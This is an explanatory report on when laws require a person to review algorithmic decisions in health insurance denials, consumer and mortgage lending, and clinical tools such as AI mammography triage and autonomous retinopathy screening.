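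Washington's law is the easiest to enforce in this case because it specifies that the reviewer must examine the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and her individual clinical circumstances. If the insurer's access logs show that the physician opened only the summary, the insurer has to argue that its two lines covered all three. The law also requires the insurer to disclose the credentials and specialties of the provider who exercised clinical oversight, which helps the requesting surgeon judge whether the right kind of doctor was involved.

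Under the federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the insurer has probably met section 422.566(d), because a qualified physician reviewed the denial before it was issued and the section doesn't define "reviewed". It has a weaker case under section 422.101(c), because the decision was supposed to be based on clinical notes that the physician never opened.

Two bills set different standards for the reviewer. Pennsylvania's HB 1925, which legislators laid on the table in May 2026, would require a provider to review the clinical records, document the assessment and exercise judgment independent of the AI's recommendation. Oklahoma's HB 3675 would require review by a qualified professional but, as Mondaq points out, would not require independent judgment or forbid reliance on the AI's output. The one-minute denial would therefore satisfy Oklahoma's bill but not Pennsylvania's.

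### Refusals that escape the trigger

An insurer can withhold care or payment without issuing a medical-necessity denial. For example, it can ask the doctor for more records and close the request if they never arrive. CMS lists failure to comply with prior authorization requirements among the permitted grounds for denial in Medicare Advantage, and section 422.566(d) requires a clinician's review only when the expected denial concerns medical necessity. In the spinal fusion example, software could ask for therapy notes that the insurer already had, and no physician would be required to check for that error.

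Delays can also escape clinician review. Under section 422.566(b)(5), an insurer's failure to approve or provide care in time counts as a determination if the delay would harm the patient's health, so the patient can challenge it. But no clinician has to approve the delay, because the insurer isn't about to issue a decision. Nebraska and Iowa bar insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a delay, but Iowa requires a qualified reviewer's decision and a written explanation only for denials and downgrades. A request may also sit in a queue for three weeks without any identifiable decision, which makes a sole-basis rule hard to apply.

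The third gap concerns payment after treatment. An insurer downcodes a claim when it pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed, such as a short visit instead of a long one. The patient has already had the care, so rules on prior authorization don't apply. Indiana's HB 1271, in force since 1 July 2026, bars insurers from using an automated tool as the sole basis for downcoding on medical-necessity grounds unless a person has first reviewed the medical record. Mondaq describes that person as an employee or contractor, while Silverboard and colleagues refer to a healthcare professional's review. The difference matters because a billing clerk could meet the first description. Indiana also bars doctors from using AI to submit claims that no person has reviewed.

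Illinois has gone further with SB 3114, which takes effect on 1 January 2028. According to RISE Health, the law will require a human to review every downcoding decision, whatever the reason, against the American Medical Association's coding guidelines.

### The insurers' reply

Some companies in the 2025 regulators' survey were using AI to deny requests or exploring it, but UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna say they don't do what these laws guard against. UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July that AI doesn't determine whether the company approves or denies care, and the other two have made similar statements, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. These statements may be accurate for those companies, but they don't describe the intentions of the whole industry.

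Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which manages billing for hospitals and doctors, accepts that the insurers' statement is technically true but objects that it omits how software sorts requests. The software approves requests it classifies as straightforward and sends the rest to clinicians, so it determines which patients could be denied. Doctors don't know the software's criteria, which can change after doctors think they have worked them out. Sutter's company represents providers in payment disputes with insurers, but insurers' own descriptions of automatic approval are consistent with her account.

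Humata Health runs WISeR in Oklahoma. Its chief executive, Jeremy Friese, said the software immediately approves 88 percent of requests when the clinical data support approval, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026). The other 12 percent of these requests presumably need some further step.

Suppose an insurer with that rate receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 deserve approval. The software approves 792 of these and sends the other 108 to clinicians, along with the 100 that don't deserve approval. Only 52 percent of the requests the clinicians see deserve approval, compared with 90 percent if they saw all 1,000. They may come to expect that a request sent to them doesn't deserve approval.

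Even so, routing could reduce the number of wrongful denials. If clinicians wrongly refuse one good request in ten, they would make 90 such mistakes by reviewing all 900 good requests and about 11 by reviewing only the 108 routed to them. Their error rate on those 108 would have to rise above 80 percent to cancel the benefit. The routing objection is therefore weak evidence that automatic approval increases wrongful denials overall, but it raises a much stronger concern about which patients receive them. If the software tends to miss good requests from patients with rare conditions or badly organised records, those patients will receive nearly all the remaining wrongful denials, and a rule about the final denial won't change that.

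Sutter wants insurers to disclose the factors their software uses and to publish approval, denial and reversal rates by service and specialty, for both routed and unrouted requests. This would be more informative than Washington's requirement that insurers report the percentage of denials that AI aided, because that percentage doesn't show how many good requests the software failed to approve. An insurer could also give clinicians some requests that the software would have approved, without marking them, and count how many they deny.

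### WISeR's first months

WISeR brought this arrangement to traditional Medicare, which had rarely used prior authorization. CMS argues that the targeted services need closer scrutiny. *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, in Financial Express, cites KFF's finding that traditional Medicare spent $12.3 billion on these services in 2024, including $10.3 billion on skin substitutes, which are used to treat wounds. Average spending per skin-substitute service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. CMS also says that WISeR does not change Medicare's coverage rules and excludes emergencies and treatments for which delay could pose a substantial risk. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that runs the pilot, said it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care".

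Doctors may skip prior authorization, but the company then reviews the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays. They have 45 days to send the records it requests, according to Forvis Mazars' *CMS WISeR Model* (2025). If they do seek approval and the company refuses, they can resubmit the request as often as they like, but they can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim (DLA Piper, 2026). A surgeon who wants an independent ruling must therefore operate without knowing whether Medicare will pay, which makes the clinician's check before the refusal unusually important.

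The companies are paid for refusals, which gives them a reason to keep that check light. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, each payment starts from Medicare's average regional spending on the service. CMS promised penalties for inappropriate determinations and high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). But the records the EFF obtained show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent, which seems small compared with the payment for another refusal that stands.

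The best evidence on WISeR's effects comes from the research letter in *JAMA* by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the change in services in the six pilot states, from 2024–2025 to the first half of 2026, with the change in the rest of the country. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that epidural steroid injections for pain fell by 15.0 percent relative to the earlier level, or 109.6 encounters a month, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5 percent, or 56.3 encounters. Together these figures imply an overall fall of about 16 percent, somewhat less than the 20 percent in some press reports. Services that didn't need prior authorization showed no significant change, according to TechTarget, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

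The letter doesn't show how much of the fall came from refusals. Some doctors may have stopped requesting approval, and some patients may have given up or gone elsewhere. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who gets regular spinal injections, told KFF Health News that he might travel to Kansas to avoid the process. The University of Washington's medical system had nearly 100 patients waiting for injections because of WISeR delays, according to a report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, and no clinician had to approve those delays.

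In Texas, 62 percent of requests were approved initially, and the rate rose to 84 percent after a physician reviewed those that had failed, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians reversed the first answer for 22 of every 38 unsuccessful requests, or 58 percent. If this was the review required before a denial, the reversals suggest that the requirement prevented many mistaken denials. If the review happened only after a doctor had received a denial and objected, the requirement did not prevent those denials. Either way, the figures fit poorly with the claim by Cohere Health, the Texas company, that its technology is "never used to deny care", quoted in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. The claim may be true of the final step, but many patients who qualified were not approved at first.

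The individual cases that doctors describe are harder to assess, but one bears directly on the clinician's role. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the refusal listed numbness as the reason the patient didn't qualify for spinal surgery. Doctors in the pilot suspect that AI is inventing or garbling facts in such cases, while Friese said he hadn't heard of any such errors. A person could also have made the mistake. Either way, the clinician who had to confirm that the request failed the criteria apparently didn't read the notes or misread them.

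CMS has acted on delays more visibly than on the quality of refusals. Within three months it had requested information or corrective action plans from at least four of the six companies. It ordered Virtix Health, which runs the pilot in Washington state, to submit a corrective action plan for missing deadlines, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. Virtix also refused more requests than it approved in that period, but a high refusal rate doesn't by itself prove that the refusals were wrong.

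In a letter published in June by the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for the number of approvals, refusals and dismissals in each state, the five most common reasons for dismissal, and appeal rates. The dismissal figures would show whether companies are turning away many requests without a clinician's review. In the summer, Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end the pilot, and CMS plans to add more services to it.

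### Employer health plans

State laws that require clinician review don't protect everyone with private insurance. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits, overrides state laws that "relate to" employer health plans. It exempts state insurance regulation, so a state can still regulate an insurer that sells coverage to an employer. But many large employers pay their workers' claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan, and states can't regulate these self-insured plans as insurers.

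Two Iowans could therefore submit the same request to the same insurer, which could process both with the same software, but HF 2635 would protect only one of them. The other would have to rely on the terms of the employer's plan and on federal rules. Those rules require a plan to consult a health professional when it decides an appeal that depends on medical judgment, but by then the plan has already issued the denial.

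Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, proposes regulating the software instead of the health plan. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, reviews her forthcoming article, *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA*. In her model Algorithm Validation Act, Oliva borrows from the Food and Drug Administration's approach to high-risk medical devices. Vendors would have to validate a coverage algorithm before anyone could use it, and regulators would monitor its performance afterwards. Vendors would also have to disclose enough for patients to appeal, and patients could sue. Each state would enforce the act through an Algorithm Policy Office with its own data scientists, biostatisticians, health services researchers and civil rights lawyers.

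Oliva argues that ERISA has never displaced general product safety laws, even when benefit plans buy the products. If courts agree, an algorithm would have to meet the same standard in insured and self-insured plans. Oliva concedes that ERISA's reach is hard to predict and that courts might disagree. If they do, she argues, only self-insured employer plans would fall outside the act. That may be too optimistic about Medicare Advantage, since federal law also displaces most state regulation of those plans.

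Monahan calls the present situation a "regime of nothing", which is too harsh for insured plans in states with clinician-review laws but closer to the truth for self-insured plans. Oliva's proposal would address the routing problem better than those laws do. A validation test could measure how often an algorithm fails to approve requests it should, and for which patients, a pattern that a clinician reviewing one proposed denial at a time can't see. However, validating the software wouldn't ensure that anyone reads a patient's full file before the insurer refuses her operation.

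## Which credit decisions must a person examine first?

US insurers generally need a clinician's approval before they refuse care as medically unnecessary, but US lenders have no equivalent duty for most loans. Software can score an application, reject it and send the letter without anyone reading the file, as long as the lender gives its reasons. In the European Union and the UK, refused applicants have a right to human intervention, but they usually have to ask for it. The US mortgage market has the most detailed rules requiring a person to act before the decision, and many of them are meant to stop lenders from lending too freely.

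### What a US lender owes a refused applicant

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination in lending. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses a consumer loan, it must give specific reasons in writing or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. It can't just write that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

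The section does not require a person to examine the application first. The official commentary's entry on "automatic denial" covers methods that reject an applicant because of a single factor, such as a bankruptcy. A lender that uses such a method must disclose the factor, but no officer has to confirm it.

The commentary also describes how a lender can turn a score into reasons. It can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the cutoff, then report the factors on which she fell furthest short. For the applicant who scored 628 against a cutoff of 640, the comparison might look like this, with invented numbers:

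| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 182 | 210 | −28 |
| Length of employment | 48 | 55 | −7 |
| Debt relative to income | 215 | 200 | +15 |
| Time at current address | 183 | 175 | +8 |
| Total | 628 | 640 | −12 |

The lender would give payment history and length of employment as its reasons. It wouldn't have to explain how either factor counted against her.

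The letter giving the reasons for a credit decision is the main safeguard for an applicant whose score of 600 reflects someone else's debts. If it cites delinquent debts and she has never missed a payment, she has good reason to check her credit report. But she may not suspect an error if the letter cites something vaguer, such as the number of her accounts.

Machine learning models make the reasons for a refusal harder to identify, because the effect of one factor can depend on all the others. The CFPB addressed this problem in two circulars. In one, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it concluded that lenders could not pick reasons from the checklist on its sample form when none of them accurately described why the model had refused the applicant.

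The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists one from 2022 on complex algorithms. The withdrawal probably changed lenders' duties less than it might appear, because the circulars interpreted a regulation that remains in force. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the agency's new rule on disparate impact, which took effect on 21 July 2026, also left that requirement in place.

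### What changes if the lender adds a reviewer

Regulation B doesn't require a lender to review applications by hand, but it affects how the lender runs a review. If a score falls in a grey band and an officer denies the loan after reading the file, the lender must draw its reasons from both the score and the officer's assessment. If the applicant passed the score but the officer refused her, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. Officers need to record their reasons when they decide, because nobody can reconstruct them later from the model. The review also has to fit within the regulation's 30-day limit, which is plenty of time to read a file but could be tight if the officer needs something from a third party.

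A lender can also close an application without deciding whether to grant credit. If information is missing, the lender can write to the applicant, say what it needs and set a reasonable deadline. If the applicant doesn't respond in time, the lender has no further obligation. This resembles the dismissals in Medicare's WISeR pilot, but Regulation B limits the practice. A lender that has enough data to decide can't give incompleteness as its reason for a denial.

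Another part of the regulation comes closest to a right to individual consideration. FDIC's guidance for bank examiners, *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), states that a lender that considers credit history must also consider, at the applicant's request, information suggesting that the history doesn't accurately reflect her creditworthiness. This could prevent a wrongful denial because she can supply the information before the lender decides. But she has to know about the problem in advance, and the rule doesn't specify that a person must consider what she sends. Colorado's SB 26-189 fills part of this gap by providing human review on request after the denial.

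### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

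In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal. Its judgment concerned SCHUFA, a large German credit agency (case C-634/21). After a bank refused a loan on the basis of a SCHUFA score, the applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose its data and erase allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

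The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection. If scoring counted only as preparation, the agency would owe no explanation because it hadn't made a decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't produced.

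A lender doesn't take a refusal outside Article 22 just by having an employee sign it after the score is produced. If 1,000 applicants score below the lender's threshold and its staff refuse 990, the lender would struggle to deny that it draws strongly on the score. It has a much better argument if staff refuse 700 after examining income and savings. The Court set no percentage, and a refusal rate can mislead because careful reviewers would often agree with an accurate score. The lender would also need records of what its reviewers examined and why they agreed.

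The judgment also helps applicants reach the right reviewer. The lender's employee may see only a score, while the agency holds the records of the debts that produced it. If those records include someone else's debts, a person at the agency can more easily find out. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court added that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

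Article 22 doesn't generally require a person to review a refusal before it is issued. A lender can either involve people meaningfully before it decides or rely on an exception and offer review afterwards. A lender with thousands of applications will probably find review on request cheaper. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also provides for human review on request. Its right to human intervention is broader than Article 22's because it covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision.

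### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act regulates credit scoring systems rather than individual refusals. Annex III classifies as high-risk any AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, except AI used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. The act also requires lenders to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

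A lender could satisfy these provisions without having anyone examine each denial. The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, and generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators evidently considered human review before a decision possible to require, but chose not to require it for credit.

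The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July, moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. A system already in use by then will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly, so a lender could keep an old scorecard for years without meeting Article 14.

### The UK's change of approach

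The UK has moved away from the EU's general prohibition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. A lender may now let software alone refuse credit, relying on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and let her respond to it, have a person intervene, and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

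These safeguards apply when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, said in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, written under the old law, that reviewers must play an active part, weigh the system's recommendation against all the available data, and have the authority and competence to reject it. This advice is still useful because a lender whose reviewers only approve what the software proposes will probably owe applicants the safeguards. But a lender that provides the safeguards doesn't have to have a person review a refusal before issuing it.

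### What "Refer" means in a mortgage file

HUD requires a person's judgment much more often for FHA-insured mortgages. Lenders must run nearly all of these loans through HUD's TOTAL scorecard, which returns "Accept" or "Refer". HUD exempts assumptions, in which a buyer takes over an existing mortgage, and a simplified type of refinancing.

Even a loan that the TOTAL scorecard accepts gets some human review. HUD's *II.A.4.e. Final Underwriting Decision (TOTAL)* (2015) requires an underwriter to assess the property appraisal and the lender to verify that everything entered into the scorecard is true, complete and consistent with the documents. An Accept mainly exempts the loan from manual review of the borrower's credit and ability to repay.

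If the software rates a loan Refer, an underwriter must judge it. HUD's *II.A.4.a. Underwriting with an Automated Underwriting System* (2015) also covers loans that the software rates as an acceptable risk but ineligible for another reason. The lender can correct the problem and score the loan again. If the problem can't be corrected in the software, the lender must resolve it under FHA rules and explain how on the underwriting form.

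Software from Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, can return a similar result, which the company's *Origination Through Closing* lists as "Refer with Caution". Manual underwriting of those loans is generally optional for the lender.

HUD's instructions to underwriters are also more specific than most of the laws on clinician review. HUD's *II.A.5.a. Credit Requirements (Manual)* (2015) requires a lender that independently checks a borrower's non-traditional credit references, such as a landlord, to confirm from public records or similar documents that the creditor exists. The lender must contact the creditor through a published address or telephone number instead of relying only on details from the applicant, and must obtain 12 months of cancelled cheques or equivalent proof of payment. An auditor could tell from the file whether the underwriter had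 taken these steps.

### When an accepted loan must go to an underwriter

Lenders also have to reverse some Accept results by hand, which HUD calls a manual downgrade. In an archived answer to lenders, HUD explained that an Accept may be invalid if the data behind it are unreliable. The main conditions in HUD's *Single Family Housing Policy Handbook 4000.1* are:

| What the lender finds | When it must downgrade the loan |
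|---|---|
| Information outside the scorecard | The scorecard can't evaluate it, or it affects whether the FHA can insure the loan |
| Disputed debts | Disputed derogatory accounts total $1,000 or more |
| Bankruptcy | The court discharged the debts within the past two years |
| Foreclosure, short sale or deed in lieu | The borrower lost title to the home within the past three years |
| Late mortgage payments, for a purchase | In the past 12 months: three payments over 30 days late, one 60 days late plus one 30 days late, or one over 90 days late |
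| Late mortgage payments, for a cash-out refinance | Any delinquency in the past 12 months |
| A mortgage missing from the application | Its payment history fails HUD's test |
| Business income | It fell by more than 20 percent over the period the lender analyses |

The periods are counted back from the date the FHA assigns the application a case number. In a short sale, the lender agrees to let the owner sell the home for less than the mortgage balance. A deed in lieu transfers the home to the lender to avoid foreclosure.

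The $1,000 limit was already in the handbook in 2015, and lenders still apply it. UHM's *FHA Manual Underwriting Job Aid*, which UHM reviewed in July 2025, includes the limit and the waiting periods after bankruptcy and foreclosure. HUD updated the handbook on 26 November 2025, but TENA's *FHA Updates Single Family Housing Policy Handbook* (2025) describes the updates as minor policy changes and technical edits.

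HUD's 2013 condition for low scores and high debts is no longer on the list because HUD removed it in 2016. HUD then tightened the scorecard in 2019, a change that Brooks (2019) described in *Manual Underwriting for Higher-Risk FHA Loans* as an order to manually underwrite applicants with low scores and high debts. The tightened scorecard can catch combinations of risks that a test with two numbers misses. But a loan officer could check the 2013 condition with a calculator, and she generally has to run the scorecard to find out whether it will refer a loan for manual underwriting.

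The downgrade conditions all guard against wrongful approvals, whereas human review in health insurance usually guards against wrongful denials. The FHA insures lenders against borrowers' defaults, so a lender that approves a bad loan can pass much of the loss to the government.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a first-time buyer with a credit score of 628 applies for an FHA mortgage. She earns $6,000 a month, and the mortgage payment would be $2,040, or 34 percent of her income. Her car loan and credit cards would bring her monthly debt payments to $2,640, or 44 percent, and the scorecard returns Accept.

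The lender's staff then notice $1,400 in unpaid collection accounts on her credit report, marked as disputed. The accounts belong to someone with a similar name, and she has asked the credit bureau to remove them. Because the total is over $1,000, the lender must downgrade the loan to Refer. HUD's *II.A.4.b. Credit Requirements (TOTAL)* (2015) excludes disputed medical debts from the total, as well as debts from identity theft or unauthorised use if a police report or the creditor's documents support the claim. It doesn't clearly exclude debts that a bureau has put on the wrong person's report.

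An underwriter now asks for a letter explaining the dispute and documents that support it. She may quickly accept that the debts aren't the buyer's, but that doesn't restore the Accept. The loan still has to meet the manual underwriting limits, which for this buyer are normally 31 percent of income for housing and 43 percent for all debts. The handbook allows 37 and 47 percent with one compensating factor, such as savings equal to three mortgage payments. The buyer will have $7,000 left after the purchase, more than the $6,120 needed for three payments, so the underwriter can approve the loan.

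If the buyer had only $4,000 left and no other compensating factor, the underwriter would have to refuse a loan of that size, even though the software had accepted it and the debts weren't the buyer's. The lender could instead offer a smaller loan with a payment of $1,860, which would bring the two ratios down to 31 and 41 percent. If the lender refused her outright, Regulation B would require it to give reasons from the underwriter's assessment, since the application had passed the scorecard.

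Human review can leave a borrower worse off than the software would have, because HUD applies stricter limits once a person takes over. The FHA has a reasonable case for this, since some credit scores ignore disputed accounts and a borrower with real debts could improve her score by disputing them. But the rule treats honest and dishonest disputes alike until an underwriter looks at the evidence, and the stricter limits still apply after that.

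The outcome also depends on whether and when the buyer notices the false debts. If the bureau removes them before the lender decides, the lender can score the loan again with a correct report and may not need a manual review. If the disputed debts total only $900, the dispute doesn't trigger a downgrade. If she never notices the debts, there is no dispute to trigger a downgrade, but they still count against her. The scorecard might then return Refer, and an underwriter would have to examine the file before the lender could refuse the loan on credit grounds. This requirement gives her more protection than a credit card applicant would have.

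The protection has a large gap because lenders can set stricter standards than HUD's, known as overlays. FCM TPO's *FHA Overlays* (2026) sets a minimum credit score of 580 in general but 620 for referred loans. The buyer with 628 would qualify for a review there, but an applicant with 600 would not. HUD's rule against denying a loan solely on the scorecard's assessment doesn't clearly prevent this, because the lender can attribute the refusal to its own minimum score. The applicant would have to find another lender willing to review the loan manually.

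### Second looks and overrides

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, US lenders generally decide for themselves whether a person reviews a denial before it is issued. Some run second-look programs, in which an experienced officer re-examines proposed denials. Lenders also use "second look" to mean passing a refused application to another company with looser standards, which gives the applicant another chance of a loan but doesn't check whether the first decision was right.

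A loan officer doing a second look can find income that the software misread or a debt that it counted twice. The officer is less likely to notice from the file alone that a debt belongs to someone else. Officers would probably catch more errors if they could call applicants, though each review would take longer.

Lenders call it a low-side override when a loan officer approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff, and a high-side override when the officer refuses one who scored above it. The FDIC's advice to treat overrides with caution might lead a lender to cap them. If a lender limited low-side overrides to 3 percent of proposed denials, an officer who reviewed 1,000 proposed denials could approve only 30 of the applicants. If she found 50 who deserved approval, she would still have to refuse 20 of them.

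Officers who approve loans as favours undermine the cutoff, but a lender can control this without capping exceptions. It can require a reason from a fixed list, ask a senior officer to approve larger exceptions, and compare repayment on loans approved as exceptions with repayment on loans just above the cutoff. HUD takes a similar approach to referred loans by limiting the borrower's debt ratios and requiring documented compensating factors. Corrections of bad data shouldn't count towards a cap, because they fix the model's input rather than override its result, as when an officer removes another person's debts from an applicant's file and runs the score again.

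High-side overrides need at least as much scrutiny as low-side ones, because the officer is refusing someone who met the lender's own standard. Regulation B requires a notice that gives the officer's reasons for the refusal. Low-side overrides produce no such notice, because the applicant got the loan despite falling short of that standard. Unless the lender requires officers to record why they made each exception, nobody can check later whether they refused the same exception to other applicants with similar files.

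## Where in clinical care must a person confirm or override an algorithm?

Hospitals and clinics use algorithms to read scans, check prescriptions and help allocate organs, and a clinician usually has to act before the output affects a patient. An override point is a step where a clinician must confirm or change the output before it becomes a diagnosis, an order or an allocation. For example, when software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, a radiologist must either dismiss the mark or recall the patient for more tests.

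Prescribing reverses the usual roles, because the doctor decides first and the software checks the decision. Suppose a doctor orders the blood thinner warfarin for a patient who already takes an antibiotic that increases the risk of bleeding. With a passive alert, a warning appears, but the order goes through unless the doctor cancels it. With a soft stop, the order waits until she dismisses the warning, usually by giving a reason. With a hard stop, she can't place the order unless she changes it or someone else, such as a pharmacist, releases it. Definitions vary, and Penn Medicine calls any alert that doesn't block the order a soft stop.

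A soft stop relies on the same doctor to look again, so it works only if she reads the warning. A hard stop can involve a second person, but the patient then has to wait for that person to answer.

### One radiologist or two

The strongest evidence on how much human review to require comes from breast screening. Under standard double reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram, although most show no cancer. Radiologists are scarce, so screening programmes would like to use a second reading only where it is likely to help.

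The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. A radiologist read every mammogram, and a second radiologist also read those that scored 10.

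This reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Having one radiologist instead of two read every examination would reduce it by about half, so few examinations can have needed a second reader. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups.

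The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has failed to detect them, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The trial used this measure because a single reader could find more cancers overall and still miss some that a second reader would have caught. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

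The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, so it passed narrowly. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented the result as a 12 percent reduction, which is too strong because the data are also compatible with an 18 percent increase. The trial is good evidence that the change did no great harm, but it doesn't show that it prevented interval cancers.

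Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, and this difference was statistically significant. To calculate it, researchers divide the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 0.805

The figure can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. For every 10,000 women, radiologists in the AI group found 14 more cancers at screening, but the group had only about two fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 12 would presumably have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and some might never have caused illness. The European position paper argues that the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were invasive but small and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but only longer follow-up can show how many of these women benefited from early treatment.

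The trial also can't show whether the benefit came from how the software assigned readers or from its help in finding suspicious areas. A programme that used the software only to assign readers might not get the same results.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* shows a weakness of the cutoff of 10, using Norwegian data. With the version of Transpara used in the Swedish trial, 87.1 percent of screen-detected cancers scored 10, but only 45.0 percent of interval cancers did. Under the Swedish rule, most women with interval cancers would therefore have had one reader, although some of those tumours were probably not yet visible. A newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5 percent of screen-detected cancers but barely changed the figure for interval cancers. Installing an update may therefore change which women get a second reader, even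 if the rule stays the same.

Software can also add human review. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score exceeded a set level, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This gives radiologists another chance to find a cancer they both missed, but it doesn't save them any work.

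### Results that no clinician interprets

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina, can blind people with diabetes, many of whom miss the yearly eye examination that would detect it. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks for the condition. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty, meaning that no physician interprets the images at the point of care. Someone at a primary care clinic photographs the patient's retinas, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy.

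The FDA's review, which Innolitics reproduces, sets out what should happen next:

| Result | What the clinic should do |
|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy detected | Refer the patient immediately to an eye-care provider |
| No result | Retest immediately or refer to an eye-care provider |
| More than mild retinopathy not detected | Strongly encourage the patient to test again at an appropriate time |

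If the software can't produce a result even after drops have widened the patient's pupils, the FDA treats the failure as a reason for a person to examine her, because she may have a cataract or retinopathy that threatens her sight.

Physicians are still supposed to review IDx-DR's results and advise patients about referrals. But patients go to an eye specialist only if the result is positive or missing, so the specialist never sees those whose disease the software failed to detect. In the main trial, IDx-DR detected more than mild retinopathy in 173 of the 198 participants who had it. The other 25 were among the 581 participants who received a negative result, or about 4 percent of that group.

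IDx-DR detected every case of retinopathy at level 43 or higher on the standard severity scale, so the people it missed generally had less advanced disease. It also wrongly flagged 65 people. Sending positive results to a specialist makes sense because a needless referral takes up an appointment, while a missed case could eventually lead to loss of sight. A clinic could also have a specialist read a random sample of the images with negative results. It should tell patients that a negative result doesn't replace a full eye examination, because IDx-DR doesn't test for glaucoma or other diseases.

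*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes trials of AEYE-DS, a newer system with a more detailed procedure for poor images. The operator could make three attempts, then give eye drops and make three more. If all six failed, the software gave no diagnosis. Across three studies, AEYE-DS detected 92 to 93 percent of cases and cleared 89 to 94 percent of people without the disease. The research team included employees of the manufacturer.

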